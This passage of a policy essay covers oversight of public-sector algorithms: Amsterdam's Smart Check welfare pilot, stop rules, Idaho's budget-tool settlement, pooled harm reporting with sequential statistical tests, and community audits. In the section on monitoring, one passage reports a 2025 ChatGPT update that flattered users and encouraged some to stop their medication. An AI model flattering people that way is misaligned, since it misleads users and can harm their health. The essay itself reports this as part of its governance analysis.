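Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess flags to a threshold set too low. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people. The city could have fixed this by raising the threshold, but the reversed bias is harder to explain.

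Some of the reversal may have been chance. Suppose half of 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, a relative difference of 22%. Even if the model treated both sexes alike, about one pilot in six would show a gap at least that large. The actual percentages may have been higher or lower, but the example shows that a few months of data can prove little about a moderate difference.

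Accounts differ on when the pilot took place. The Pulitzer Center reports that officials set March 2023 as the start. The city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the public Algorithm Register gives April to July, and Lighthouse Reports gives June to August.

The accounts also differ on what caseworkers did, which matters more. According to the Pulitzer Center, a human reviewed each application at the same time as the model. Lighthouse Reports states that the model fully replaced the old selection process, so the city could no longer compare the two. The register describes an enforcement employee who checked whether each flagged application deserved investigation. This could explain part of the disagreement, because a person did review applications, but only after the model had flagged them. If so, the finding that Smart Check was no better than caseworkers rests on a comparison with earlier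 periods, when the applicants may have been different.

The project team wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that he had decided to stop the pilot. (Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the end of the whole project to autumn 2024.) The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The city last changed the algorithm's register entry in September 2025. The entry lists the algorithm as out of use but still describes it as better than staff at selecting applications.

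The Participation Council outlasted the pilot by only two months. In December 2023 the executive proposed abolishing it, and the city council agreed in January 2024. According to Gemeente Amsterdam's *intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024), an evaluation had found that the arrangement was not working properly. The decision does not mention Smart Check, and the timing alone does not show that the city was punishing its critics.

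For the next year the city consulted client organisations without an ordinance. Then Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025) created a successor council with up to 12 members and more staff support. The new council can still only give advice, which the executive must weigh. The executive picked the first members and can remove a member for poor functioning or other weighty reasons. Former members of the old council cannot join. The city says this gives others a turn, but it also means that nobody on the new council was a member when the city ignored the old council's advice about Smart Check.

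### How far the council was right

Van der Vliet said the prospect of a discriminatory computer system was "precisely one of the reasons" the council had opposed the pilot. The model did end up biased, although against Dutch people and women and not against migrants. Three bodies with far more technical expertise had approved the project, so the council's distrust was at least as good a guide as their assessments.

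But the council's letter relied mainly on arguments about fundamental rights and proportionality, which no pilot could confirm or refute. Even if Smart Check had worked perfectly, it would have scored every applicant to find errors by a few. A council that objects to this in principle should not need the model to fail, and relying on the failure weakens its case because somebody may build a better model next year.

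Officials can point out that stopping the pilot did not make the welfare process fair. The city went back to using caseworkers who, by its own analysis, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch applicants. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, said that stopping was "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times. When reporters asked van der Vliet about discrimination by caseworkers, she said the council had always said it existed.

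This makes the council's position consistent, but it does not help the women whom caseworkers wrongly send to investigators. Smart Check's developers measured the bias of the process they wanted to replace, which is valuable and which few deployers do. They could have done this without building a model, and the city could still use the results to train caseworkers or have a second person check some of their referrals.

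The city's advisory process failed when the two sides disagreed about whether to continue. Under a duty to give reasons, the executive would have had to explain publicly why scoring everyone was proportionate, and it might have had a good answer. The two sides could also have agreed in 2022 on what result would end the project, so that Groot Wassink would not have had to decide in 2023 whether the bias was bad enough to end it.

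### Writing a stop rule

A stop rule is a condition, set in advance, under which a deployer suspends or withdraws its system. Smart Check's team had something like one, because it knew the city would cancel the project if the team could not correct the bias. But nobody seems to have decided how large a gap would be too large. After the pilot, the project manager, Paul de Koning, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating. No pilot of this size could have shown that definitely, so the rule, taken literally, would have ended any project. A lenient official could also have read it as permission for another year of testing.

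A usable rule specifies what the agency will count, how many cases it will examine, who will do the counting, which result triggers the rule, what happens next and who may restart the system. The home-care agency could write one for the arrangement in which the system grants care automatically and caseworkers decide the cases it would refuse. About 1.3% of refusals are wrong (42 of 3,204 a year) if caseworkers make few mistakes, and 6.7% (240 of 3,572) if they tend to repeat the system's.

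If independent assessors visit 300 people whom the agency refused during the trial, they should find about four wrong refusals in the good case and 20 in the bad one. The agency and the panel could agree that finding more than ten triggers the rule. This threshold would wrongly stop the good arrangement in fewer than one in 100 trials and miss the bad one in about one in 100.

Participants may think a limit of ten is too high, because it allows a rate of about 107 wrong refusals a year. If they lowered it to five, the rule would also stop the good arrangement in about one trial in five. A larger sample would reduce this problem but cost more. Once the panel has these numbers, it can discuss the choice sensibly.

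The agency would need a separate rule for the minority. If 30 of the 300 visits were to minority applicants and 2% of refusals in that group were wrong, the assessors would have a 55% chance of finding no mistakes among those 30. They should therefore visit many more minority applicants than a random sample would include.

What the agency does after stopping matters just as much. If it handed all decisions back to caseworkers, wrong refusals would rise to 1,134 a year. The rule should therefore leave automatic grants running and suspend only refusals, so that nobody is refused until an assessor has visited. Amsterdam's experience suggests agreeing on this beforehand, since the city fell back on a process that nobody had corrected.

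### A settlement that a court can enforce

Participants may doubt that an agency will obey a rule it wrote itself. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, adults with developmental disabilities in Idaho obtained conditions that a federal court can enforce.

Medicaid is the American public health programme for people on low incomes. As the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2016) explains, states may pay for services at home for participants who give up their entitlement to institutional care. Idaho's Department of Health and Welfare used software, the "budget tool", to calculate how much each participant could spend. When the department reduced their budgets, participants sued. In March 2016 the court found the tool so unreliable and arbitrary that it violated their right to due process.

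The two sides then negotiated a settlement. The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2016, ACLU of Idaho's copy) required the department to replace the tool with the help of a consultant whom both sides accepted. Until the new tool was fully in use, each person received at least their highest budget since July 2011.

Participants gained influence over the new tool in two ways. First, the department had to report to them in clear language, ask for their comments and review those comments at least every six months, but the comments were only advisory. Second, their lawyers could object to the department's plan for regularly testing the tool. If the two sides could not agree, a dispute procedure followed, and the plan needed the court's approval in any case. The settlement did not give participants a comparable right to object to the choice of tool.

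Because of that gap, the department eventually had to start again. It had chosen an assessment called SIS-A, whose publisher kept the user's manual secret. In 2021 participants asked to see the manual, which they might need in order to show that an assessor had scored them wrongly, but the publisher refused. In 2023 a judge ruled that completely denying them access during appeals "defies logic and is antithetical to principles of due process", as the ACLU of Idaho (2023) reported. The publisher then stopped working with Idaho.

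The original goal was to finish by 2019. The court later set a deadline of June 2022, which the department also missed. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025), the judge found the department in civil contempt and ordered it to pay the participants' lawyers for a year of monitoring. He acknowledged that the department had made serious efforts and called one of its defences "a close call". The court had already appointed a special master, an outside expert who helps the two sides choose and introduce a new tool. In September 2025 Idaho Medicaid was still holding public sessions on how to select the tool, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025).

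Binding force may have produced a decade of litigation, but it may also have kept Idaho from adopting a tool whose scoring people could not check when they appealed, which is much of what they had sued about. If participants had only been able to comment, Idaho might have had that tool in 2022.

The protected budgets seem to have done more for participants than the right to comment or object. They kept delay from cutting the budgets of people already in the programme and gave the state a financial reason to finish. The protection was presumably weaker for people who joined later, since they had no budget from before the disputed tool. An agency can offer a similar guarantee without a lawsuit by promising that existing clients keep their care until the new system has passed its tests.

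Idaho's experience also shows why participants need a say before the deployer chooses a product. If the department had needed their agreement to adopt SIS-A, their lawyers could have asked for the manual at the start. The department would have lost a few weeks looking for another tool instead of several years of work.

### When a veto is defensible

De Koning thought the whole Participation Council would never have supported Smart Check. If he was right, a veto would have ended the project in March 2022, before the pilot exposed real applicants to it and before the city had spent all of its €535,000. The city would also have lost the chance to find out whether the idea worked.

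Before giving a panel a veto, a deployer can ask its members what result would persuade them to accept the system. If they can name one, such as fewer wrongful investigations of every group they care about, the two sides should write it down as a condition for launch, and a veto may be unnecessary. If nothing would persuade them, they object to the policy itself rather than the system's design. Fifteen people appointed by the executive have a weak claim to settle a policy for Amsterdam's roughly 35,000 welfare recipients and the taxpayers who fund their benefits. A project team's claim is no better, though, and the city's elected councillors learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to begin. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, felt that officials were informing the council rather than asking it to decide.

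There is a good argument for giving affected people more than an advisory role when a deployer tests a system on them, because applicants who need money for rent cannot decline to take part in a pilot. A panel's consent is a poor substitute for the applicants' own, since nobody authorised the panel to speak for them, but it is better than letting the people who run the experiment decide alone.

The case for a veto is stronger when the harm falls on the panel's own group, the benefit goes mostly to others, and the group can accept the present arrangement. Smart Check came fairly close to meeting these conditions. The city would have received the expected savings, wrongly flagged applicants would have faced the investigations, and the council preferred the caseworkers despite their bias. The home-care agency's automatic grants are the opposite case. If caseworkers currently decide everything,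 a panel that blocked the new arrangement would cause about 91 more wrong refusals a month, nearly all of them affecting applicants who were not on the panel.

A small panel's vote may also differ from what its group wants. Suppose 40% of all applicants would reject a system. If the agency drew 15 of them at random and a simple majority could block it, the panel would block the system 21% of the time. If blocking required ten votes, the panel would do so only 3% of the time. But if 60% of applicants opposed the system, a panel that needed ten votes would fail to block it about 60% of the time. Quotas make the panel's votes even less representative, so the agency should survey a larger number of applicants before it treats a close vote as the group's decision.

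Giving the panel more power also gives the deployer more reason to control who sits on it. Amsterdam's executive already appointed the members of a body that could only advise. If that body had had a veto, the executive might have looked for more agreeable members, so an outside organisation should choose the members of any panel with a veto.

A limited veto avoids some of these problems. The panel could have a lasting veto over something narrow, such as the use of care records to look for fraud. Ten of its 15 members could also block the launch of the whole system until an elected body had read their reasons and voted in public. Green would already require an elected body or the public to approve high-stakes systems, but here the politicians would read the objection in the panel's own words. In Amsterdam, this would have put the dispute before the city council in spring 2022, a year before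 most council members had heard of Smart Check.

The elected body also needs a deadline, because otherwise it could block the system by never voting. During the wait, the home-care agency can reduce the harm from the delay by having caseworkers re-examine refusals that conflict with the system's recommendations.

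## Monitoring the system through reports from affected people

A stop rule protects people only if someone notices that the system has crossed the limit. The home-care agency can test the system on old cases before launch, but afterwards the developer updates the software, hospitals discharge patients earlier, and someone shortens the form. Applicants and their families often feel the effects first. People affected by Robodebt complained within months, but the department treated one fault as many separate mistakes.

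### Reports about one system

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people affected by a particular system report their bad experiences with it to an administrator. The administrator combines the reports over time to work out how the system behaves, and is committed to acting on certain results. A suggestion box also collects reports, but nobody has to combine them or act on them. The best-known public databases of AI incidents mostly collect news stories about many different systems, so their combined entries reveal little about any one system.

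Sometimes people expose a system's problems informally. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and users complained online that it flattered them and even encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Dai and colleagues think the complaints worked partly because the problem affected all kinds of users and produced funny or alarming posts. A letter refusing an 84-year-old help with washing will probably not spread as widely.

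They know of no public reporting mechanism of this kind in mainstream use for AI. The evidence therefore comes mostly from other fields.

### Looking for patterns or settling single cases

The United States collects reports of health problems after vaccination in the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS). Patients, doctors, manufacturers and members of the public can all report a problem, whether or not they believe the vaccine caused it (McCormick 2026, *Postvaccine Hepatitis Reports More Often Serious in Children vs Adults*). The FDA, the drug regulator that runs VAERS with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, now publishes these reports in real time and shows them alongside those on drugs and other products.

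Officials use the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) to check whether a health problem is unusually common after a particular vaccine. They can do this without establishing what caused each individual case. After COVID-19 vaccination began, doctors described individual cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. Researchers later analysed the reports together and found that the increased risk was concentrated in young men.

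The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, by contrast, forwards each complaint about a bank to that bank, which must respond. This may get a customer her money back, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or law that came from patterns in the complaints. Such influence could be hard to see from outside. Academics have, however, found worrying trends in the same database.

Rules on AI incidents mostly follow the bureau's approach. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that incident reports in the EU trigger individual investigations and nobody has a mandate to consolidate them. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) points to a better model in the EU's financial rules, which require firms to add together IT incidents that share a root cause. At the home-care agency, thirty people might each lose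 an hour of help a week. No single loss would count as a serious incident, but together they might reveal a badly worded question.

The agency still has to settle individual cases, because someone who has lost her morning visit needs it back this week, whatever the overall pattern of reports. Each report should therefore go into the common record and, if the person wants, also start an appeal.

### How drivers pooled their pay data

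Affected people can also collect data without waiting for a deployer. In *FairFare*, Calacci, Rao and colleagues (2025) describe a web tool they designed with a Colorado union to find out how much of each fare Uber kept. Drivers had heard from angry passengers who had paid far more than the drivers received.

The researchers first suggested that drivers put a QR code in their cars so that passengers could enter the fare they had paid. Union members warned that passengers might complain and Uber might then deactivate the driver. The researchers instead found a payroll service that could retrieve both the fare and the driver's pay from the driver's account, with the driver's consent.

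The union recruited 45 drivers, whose records covered 76,625 rides. On average Uber kept 30% of the fare. Its share peaked at about 44% around 2021 and 2022 and fell to about 24% in 2024. Before they saw their own figures, drivers guessed that Uber kept 55%. They considered 21% fair, and Uber actually kept 33% from those who answered. The data therefore supported their complaint, although they had overestimated Uber's share.

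In June 2024 Colorado passed a law that requires platforms to show drivers and passengers, after each ride, what the passenger paid and what the driver received. Organisers said the data had prepared them for the negotiations and influenced the bill. The evidence for this is modest, because Calacci and colleagues interviewed only two organisers and could not trace any wording in the law to the data. The averages made poor campaign material, and organisers got much more use out of rides on which Uber had kept 80% or more.

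One advantage of FairFare over a complaints system is that it collects records of ordinary rides as well as bad ones. Drivers who join a union's study are probably not typical, but they cannot send in records from only their worst days. An organisation of home-care clients could similarly collect its members' decision letters, including those that granted everything the client had asked for.

### Choosing an administrator

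| Administrator | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A deployer that runs its own system | Knows when the system changed and can fix it | Can ignore the results or keep them secret |
| An organisation that bought the system | Can change how staff use it and press the developer | May not know why the system fails |
| An outside body | Can publish the results or go to court | Lacks the deployer's data and often lacks stable funding |

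A hospital that buys software to write up doctors' appointments is an example of the second kind. If clinicians report that the software makes mistakes with medicines that patients take on a schedule, the hospital can warn its staff while the developer works on a correction. The home-care agency would have the same relationship with its software supplier, but the people reporting would be applicants the agency had refused, so they would have more reason than the hospital's clinicians to doubt that it wants to hear from them.

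Outside bodies have trouble surviving. UberCheats, a browser extension that helped couriers check their pay, no longer exists, according to Dai and colleagues. Foundations fund many such projects, and the money runs out. An outside body may instead be an established organisation. In *Bad If True*, the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports proposes to collect people's accounts of digital harms itself.

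For the home-care agency, it seems best to have an outside organisation collect the reports and hold the names, while the agency supplies the number of applicants in each group and the date of every change to the system. The agency should pay for several years in advance, so that it cannot end the contract after a bad result.

### From a share of reports to a relative risk

Suppose the organisation has received 100 reports of wrong refusals, 20 of them from the minority that makes up 10% of applicants. The minority's share of reports is twice its share of applicants. This could mean that the system wrongly refuses members of the minority more often, or that they are more likely to report a wrong refusal. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) shows how to separate the two explanations, given one assumption.

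The number of reports per applicant equals the number of harms per applicant multiplied by the number of reports per harm. This is true of the minority and of all applicants together. Dividing the minority's figures by the overall ones gives

*share of reports ÷ share of applicants = relative risk × relative reporting*

Relative risk is the minority's rate of harm divided by the average rate, and relative reporting is its number of reports per harm divided by the average number. The left side is 20% ÷ 10% = 2. If the minority's share of reports is at least *β* times its share of applicants, and it files at most *b* times as many reports per harm as the average, then

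*relative risk ≥ β ÷ b*

If the minority reports at most 1.25 times as readily as the average, the observed ratio of 2 suggests a relative risk of at least 2 ÷ 1.25 = 1.6. The average includes the minority, so a relative risk of 1.6 means that its members are wrongly refused about 1.7 times as often as other applicants.

The formula requires the group's share of the population. McCormick describes an analysis of VAERS reports that mention hepatitis, in which reports about children were more often serious than those about adults. Without the number of doses given, the analysis could not show whether any vaccine raises the risk. An outside body that knows only how many minority applicants complained has the same problem, and usually only the agency can supply the missing figure.

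The value of *b* is the weak point, because reports per harm include mistaken reports. Suppose the agency refuses 3,204 people a year, 42 of them wrongly. If half of those 42 and a tenth of the people it refused correctly file reports, it receives 337 reports, only 21 of which concern real errors. Now suppose the minority suffers exactly its share of wrong refusals but receives 20% of the correct ones, perhaps because a local clinic advises everyone to apply. Its members would file about 19% of the reports, so their relative reporting would be 1.9, well above the assumed limit of 1.25, although their relative risk is 1.

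Reports can also understate the harm to a group. If the system wrongly refuses its members three times as often as average, but fear makes them a third as likely to report it, the group's share of reports will look normal. A normal share therefore doesn't prove that a group is safe, though a high share can be a reason to investigate.

### Checking after every report

The organisation will want to check the figures after each report to notice problems as early as possible, but an ordinary statistical test is unsuitable for this. Even if nothing is wrong, a test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, so an organisation that keeps repeating it will almost certainly get one eventually.

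A sequential test allows repeated checks. One version that Dai and colleagues use works like a series of bets. The organisation starts with one unit of imaginary money and, before each report arrives, bets part of it that the report will come from the minority. The odds are fair if the minority files exactly 15% of reports, or 1.5 times its share of applicants. If the minority's true share of reports is 15% or less, the money does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%. The organisation can therefore check after every report for years and raise an alarm at 20 units, with a total false-alarm risk of at most 5%.

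If the minority's true share of reports is 20%, the best bet multiplies the money by 1.333 (0.20 ÷ 0.15) after a report from the minority and by 0.941 (0.80 ÷ 0.85) after any other report. After 20 minority reports out of 100, the organisation has about 2.5 units. This is far too little to trigger an alarm, which is appropriate because a group that files 15% of reports would file at least 20 of the first 100 about one time in ten.

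The logarithm of the money grows on average by

*0.20 × ln(0.20 ÷ 0.15) + 0.80 × ln(0.80 ÷ 0.85) ≈ 0.00904*

per report. To reach 20 units, the organisation needs about ln(20) ÷ 0.00904, or roughly 330 reports. If it tests ten groups at once, it has more chances of a false alarm. The simple correction is to divide the 5% by ten, which means that a group must reach 200 units before it triggers an alarm. That takes about 590 reports.

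These figures are a minimum for the average, because they assume that the organisation knows the best bet beforehand, whereas the real test has to estimate it from the reports. Dai and colleagues also describe a simpler test that counts the group's reports and compares the total with a rising limit. By their formula, this test would need about 840 reports for one group and 1,090 for ten. It is only approximately valid, and a strict version needs about 1,670 and 2,160 reports respectively.

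Passing the test at a threshold of 1.5 shows only that the relative risk is at least 1.5 ÷ 1.25 = 1.2, not 1.6. The table gives the minimum number of reports for other thresholds, assuming the minority files 20% of the reports.

| Threshold *β* | Relative risk shown if *b* = 1.25 | Reports, one group | Reports, ten groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | Above 1 | 130 | 240 |
| 1.5 | Above 1.2 | 330 | 590 |
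| 1.75 | Above 1.4 | 1,430 | 2,540 |

Showing a relative risk of 1.6 would require a threshold of 2, but the minority files exactly twice its share, so no number of reports would reliably pass that test. The organisation should start with a low threshold and raise it as reports accumulate, which this kind of test allows.

Monitoring could also use a less strict correction for multiple tests. *Sequential FDR and pFDR control under arbitrary dependence* (Hankin and Bartroff, 2024) presents a method that limits the share of alarms that are false, rather than the chance of any false alarm. In simulations, sequential tests needed on average 45% to 65% fewer observations than tests with a fixed sample size. The paper also applies the method to the Yellow Card database, Britain's collection of reports of suspected side effects from medicines.

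### Results on vaccine and mortgage data

Dai and colleagues replayed VAERS reports of myocarditis after COVID-19 vaccination in the order they arrived in 2021. They tested 29 groups defined by age and sex, with a 10% limit on false alarms. At a threshold of 2, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241, on 8 May. The approximate counting test flagged the men after 34 reports, on 22 February.

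Researchers might therefore have identified young men as the group at risk much sooner than they did. But the replay had the benefit of hindsight, because Dai and colleagues selected reports that mentioned myocarditis, which someone in early 2021 would first have had to suspect. They also had to estimate how many young men had received the vaccine from separate figures for age and sex. A group can also be over-represented because its members get an illness more often even without the vaccine, so researchers would still need to investigate the vaccine after such a result.

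Their mortgage example is closer to home care because it concerns refusals. They used 2019 data on about 183,000 American loan applicants and defined harm as a refusal despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio. Nobody had filed reports, so they simulated three patterns of reporting across 115 groups. The table shows the average number of reports the betting test needed before it flagged any group.

| Threshold | Financially healthy people report more | Everyone refused reports | Financially weak people report more |
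|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 638 | 519 | 403 |
| 1.4 | 1,542 | 1,073 | 718 |
| 1.6 | 4,157 | 2,714 | 1,688 |
| 1.8 | about 16,400 | 9,977 | 4,629 |

At a threshold of 1.2, the first group the test flagged had a true relative risk of about 1.7 under all three patterns, so it found groups that lenders really had treated worse. The number of reports required rises steeply with the threshold, as it does for the home-care agency.

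The quick approximate test was less reliable. When financially weak people reported more and the threshold was 1.6, it raised an alarm after an average of 271 reports, but the groups it flagged had an average relative risk of only 1.05. An agency acting on such an alarm would have investigated a group that lenders had treated almost normally.

The simulation also suggests that 1.25 is too low a value for *b*. When everyone who was refused filed a report, one group filed 2.3 times as many reports per real harm as the average. With *b* at 2.3, the home-care minority's ratio of 2 would mean only that its relative risk is at least 0.87, so the ratio would not be evidence of extra harm. The agency can reduce this problem by checking reports and counting only the confirmed ones in the test.

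But confirmed reports may be too rare for this test. If the agency wrongly refuses 42 people a year and half of them report it, collecting 130 confirmed reports takes about six years. If it wrongly refuses 240 people a year, collecting them takes about one year. The test is therefore most useful for systems that make many mistakes or decide about very many people, and an agency of this size cannot rely on it alone.

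### People who do not report, and people who report together

Many people will not report because they do not know that software was involved in the decision to refuse them. Many hospitals also have no consistent way to link a safety problem to a particular AI system, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting*. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) offers a template report form that asks for the system's name, version and setup, which a home-care applicant cannot provide.

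The agency should print a case number on every letter so that the organisation can look up the other details of the case. The form then only needs to ask what happened, what help the person needs and whether anyone is in danger. Every letter, including those that grant care, should mention the reporting line, because someone who gets too few hours may also have been harmed. Relatives, carers and district nurses should be able to report too.

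Others know about the reporting line but are afraid to use it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that some systems accept anonymous or confidential reports to encourage people to come forward. Anonymity protects people best, but nobody can call an anonymous applicant back, restore her care or tell whether she has reported twice. Confidential reports to an outside organisation are a reasonable compromise. FairFare stores names separately from ride data and lets drivers delete their records, though a court could still order the researchers to hand over the data they hold. The organisation receiving the reports should tell people about that risk.

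Anything that makes people more likely to report also changes what the number of reports means. In October 2026 the US health department announced that it would pay doctors who report suspected vaccine side effects (Alvarado, 2026, *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting*). Reports could then increase without any change in harm. The same could happen if the home-care agency translated its form into the minority's language. Translating it would still be a good idea, but the agency should record the date of the change and be careful when comparing reports from the months before and after.

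Coordinated reports can distort the test much faster. With the bet described earlier, eleven minority reports in a row at the start would turn one unit into more than 20 and set off the alarm. A hostile campaign could do this, but so could a charity that helps eleven people fill in the form. The test assumes that reports arrive more or less independently, and in both cases they do not. The organisation should accept only one report per decision, ask how people heard about the line, and check a random sample of any sudden batch. It should not discard reports merely because someone organised them, since people who are ill or do not speak the language might not report without help.

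Small groups are the hardest to protect with statistics. Suppose deaf people who live alone make up 2% of applicants and file 4% of reports. They are over-represented by the same factor as the larger minority, but the test at a threshold of 1.5 would need at least 1,900 reports instead of 330. An agency that waited for statistical proof would in practice never act for them. One deaf man's account of an assessor who kept phoning him may be enough to show what is wrong, and the agency can check it in an hour.

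Consumer Reports suggests a "Bad if true" list for such cases. The list would record possible harms before anyone has confirmed them and rank them partly by how much damage they would do. New evidence could move an item up, down or off the list. The proposal is for a public register of digital harms, but a one-page list at the agency would work just as well. For example, "The system refuses people whose carer has recently died" would go near the top after a single report.

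### Acting on the reports

The agency should decide in advance what each kind of signal leads to. For example:

| Signal | Response | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| One credible report that someone has lost essential care | Restore the care and visit the person | Two days |
| Three reports that seem to share a cause | Find the cause and search past refusals for similar cases | Two weeks |
| A group passes the test at a threshold of 1.25 | Send independent assessors to more refused applicants from that group | One month |
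| More than ten wrong refusals in 300 random visits | Suspend refusals under the stop rule | At once |

Here reports lead to checks, and whether refusals stop depends on what the checks find. A dishonest campaign could therefore waste some visits but could not shut the system down. Checks take time, and people go without care while they wait. Under the first row, the agency reduces this harm by restoring essential care before it knows whether the system was at fault.

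Random visits matter most because they reach people who never complain. If one wrongly refused person in ten reports it, an agency that wrongly refuses 240 people hears from 24 of them. The 300 random visits would reveal about 20 wrong refusals, most of them unreported. The agency should count its extra visits to minority applicants separately so they do not distort the overall rate.

Repeating the visits every year makes a false alarm more likely. Suppose the agency makes 300 visits a year and its refusals are wrong only 1.3% of the time. A limit of ten has about a 1% chance of wrongly stopping the system within five years, compared with about a two in three chance for a limit of five. Participants who preferred the stricter limit for a single trial may want to reconsider it for permanent use, or ask for more visits.

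To help explain the figures, the assessors should interview everyone they find to have been wrongly refused, asking whether they reported it and, if not, why. If three of 20 did, the reporting rate is about 15%, although with so few people it could plausibly be from 3% to 38%. The reasons people give for not reporting may be more useful than the percentage. If several say they took the letter for a final decision, the agency can reword it the same week. Over several years, the answers would also give some idea of whether the minority reports more or less readily than others, a difference whose size has to be assumed in the formula.

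Somebody other than the agency's managers has to review this evidence regularly. A standing panel could meet every two months, made up of members of the original panel of 15, representatives of an organisation that represents clients, and an independent statistician. It would see the reports with names removed, the counts for each group, the results of the visits and a list of changes to the system. Members should leave at different times so that someone always remembers what the agency promised.

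The panel should decide whether the system has met the agreed stop rule, because managers can always ask for another month of data. The panel also needs a limited power to act on dangers that nobody foresaw when the rule was written. For example, ten of 15 members could suspend refusals for two weeks while assessors investigate. At roughly 65 refusals a week, this would delay about 130 decisions. Some people who are not entitled to care would keep it a little longer, which is acceptable if the suspicion is serious. Monthly pauses would become expensive, but a limit of two a year would prevent that.

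The agency controls most of the data, so it could weaken the panel by delivering the data late or changing how it counts. The agreement should therefore treat missing data as a warning sign. If the figures are more than a month late, the agency should stop issuing refusals until the panel has them.

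## Outside audits, complaints and court cases

The panel and the stop rule protect the home-care agency's applicants only while the agency keeps its promises. Suppose new managers dissolve the panel, end the outside organisation's contract and answer every report with a standard letter. Applicants and the groups that support them then have five main routes, listed here from cheapest to most expensive:

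| Route | Evidence needed | Time in known cases | What it can achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information request | None, only a precise question | At once in Amsterdam, over a year elsewhere | Documents, code and counts |
| Pooled personal data | People willing to share their files | One to three months per request under the GDPR | Proof that a fault recurs |
| Outside audit | Interviews, files or test results | Eight months of tests in Amsterdam | Public findings, but no power to enforce them |
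| Ombudsman or regulator | A documented complaint, preferably about a pattern | Six months (Australian aged care) to six years (Uber) | Recommendations, or orders and fines |
| Court | Sworn statements and official documents | Two months to more than three years in South Africa | Binding orders, unless an appeal suspends them |

A group should not simply follow the order of the table. Regulators can take years, so it makes sense to complain before an audit is finished. Time limits for going to court can be short, so the group should ask a lawyer about them at the start.

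### Information requests and personal files

Anyone can use a freedom of information law to ask a public body for documents. A client organisation should make its request specific, because the public body can more easily refuse a request for "everything about the algorithm". It could ask for the contract with the software supplier, the impact assessment, any test of the reviewers, the number of refusals in each group and the date of every software update.

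Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, asked Amsterdam in early 2023 for the documents, code and data behind Smart Check. The city complied immediately, which surprised the journalists, who had fought for more than a year to get similar material elsewhere.

An authority's admission that it has no record can also be useful. Rotterdam told the journalists that it had never run code to test whether its fraud model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. France's social security agency, CNAF, confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias. After these answers, neither authority can defend its model by saying that somebody had checked it for bias, though the answers don't prove that either model was biased.

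Under Article 15 of the GDPR, people can ask an organisation for a copy of the data it holds about them. The organisation normally has a month to reply, or three in complicated cases. In *Community-led AI Audits*, Galdon-Clavell, Wu and Byrum suggest that community members make these requests and give the results to an auditor. An applicant's file may show what the system recorded or inferred about her, which the refusal letter often leaves out.

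Suppose 60 people who were refused home care pool their files, and 18 files wrongly state that a relative lives with the applicant. Eighteen identical mistakes are hard to dismiss as chance, and the agency can search for the same error in its other refusals. The 30% rate can't be assumed to hold for all refusals, since the 60 people volunteered, possibly because of this error. The organisation should also collect files from people who received care. If the error is just as common among them, it may not have caused the refusals.

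Whoever collects the files becomes responsible for the health records in them. Galdon-Clavell and colleagues recommend written consent that states what the auditor will collect, how long they will keep it and who they will share it with. In a small town, an age and a rare illness can identify someone even after names are removed.

### Audits without the deployer's cooperation

Galdon-Clavell and colleagues describe the method of the Eticas Foundation, which audits algorithms together with the people they affect. Auditors and the community first choose a system, study how it works in practice, map the people involved and find out what data they can legally obtain. They then form alliances with local organisations and design the study. Finally, they collect and analyse the data and make recommendations. Eticas advises agreeing early on what the community will do with the results, since a lawsuit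 needs different evidence from a campaign.

The audit method depends on what outsiders can safely try. Azul, a tool used by the insurer Zurich in Spain, estimates people's age, body mass index and whether they smoke from a webcam image, and uses the estimates to price life insurance. Eticas wanted to know how Azul treated people with Down syndrome, so Cedown Jerez, an organisation they already trusted, recruited participants who donated their data. Asking for an insurance quote creates no obligation. A false application for home care could be an offence and would take up a caseworker's time, so auditors of the home-care agency would have to rely on interviews and real files.

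Eticas did something similar with RisCanvi, a system that assesses the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Almost no data on its results was public. Iridia, a prisoners' rights organisation, helped Eticas find and interview prisoners, prison staff and a person who validated the system's assessments. Eticas then tested the system's predictions statistically, using proxy data in place of the records it could not get.

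The prisoners, who were most affected by the system, knew the least about it. Staff said they did not know how it worked and did not feel able to contradict its risk levels. This is good evidence of weak human review because it comes from the reviewers themselves. The statistical part calls for more caution, because a good system could look bad if the proxy data matched the real records poorly. Galdon-Clavell and colleagues are also writing about their own organisation's work. None of their three case studies reports that a deployer changed its system afterwards.

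Eticas also worked with survivors to audit VioGén, the Spanish system that rates the risk women face from violent partners. Police kept VioGén's rating in 95% of cases, so they corrected at most 50 of every 1,000 ratings. If 100 of those 1,000 ratings had been wrong, officers would have left at least half of the errors uncorrected.

Survivors can help find such errors because they know what happened after the rating. A woman can also say whether the officer asked about threats to her children, or whether she was too frightened to answer fully on the night she went to the police. But survivors' accounts cannot cover the worst failures, because some women whose risk the system underestimated may be dead. In those cases, auditors would have to ask the women's families or search court records.

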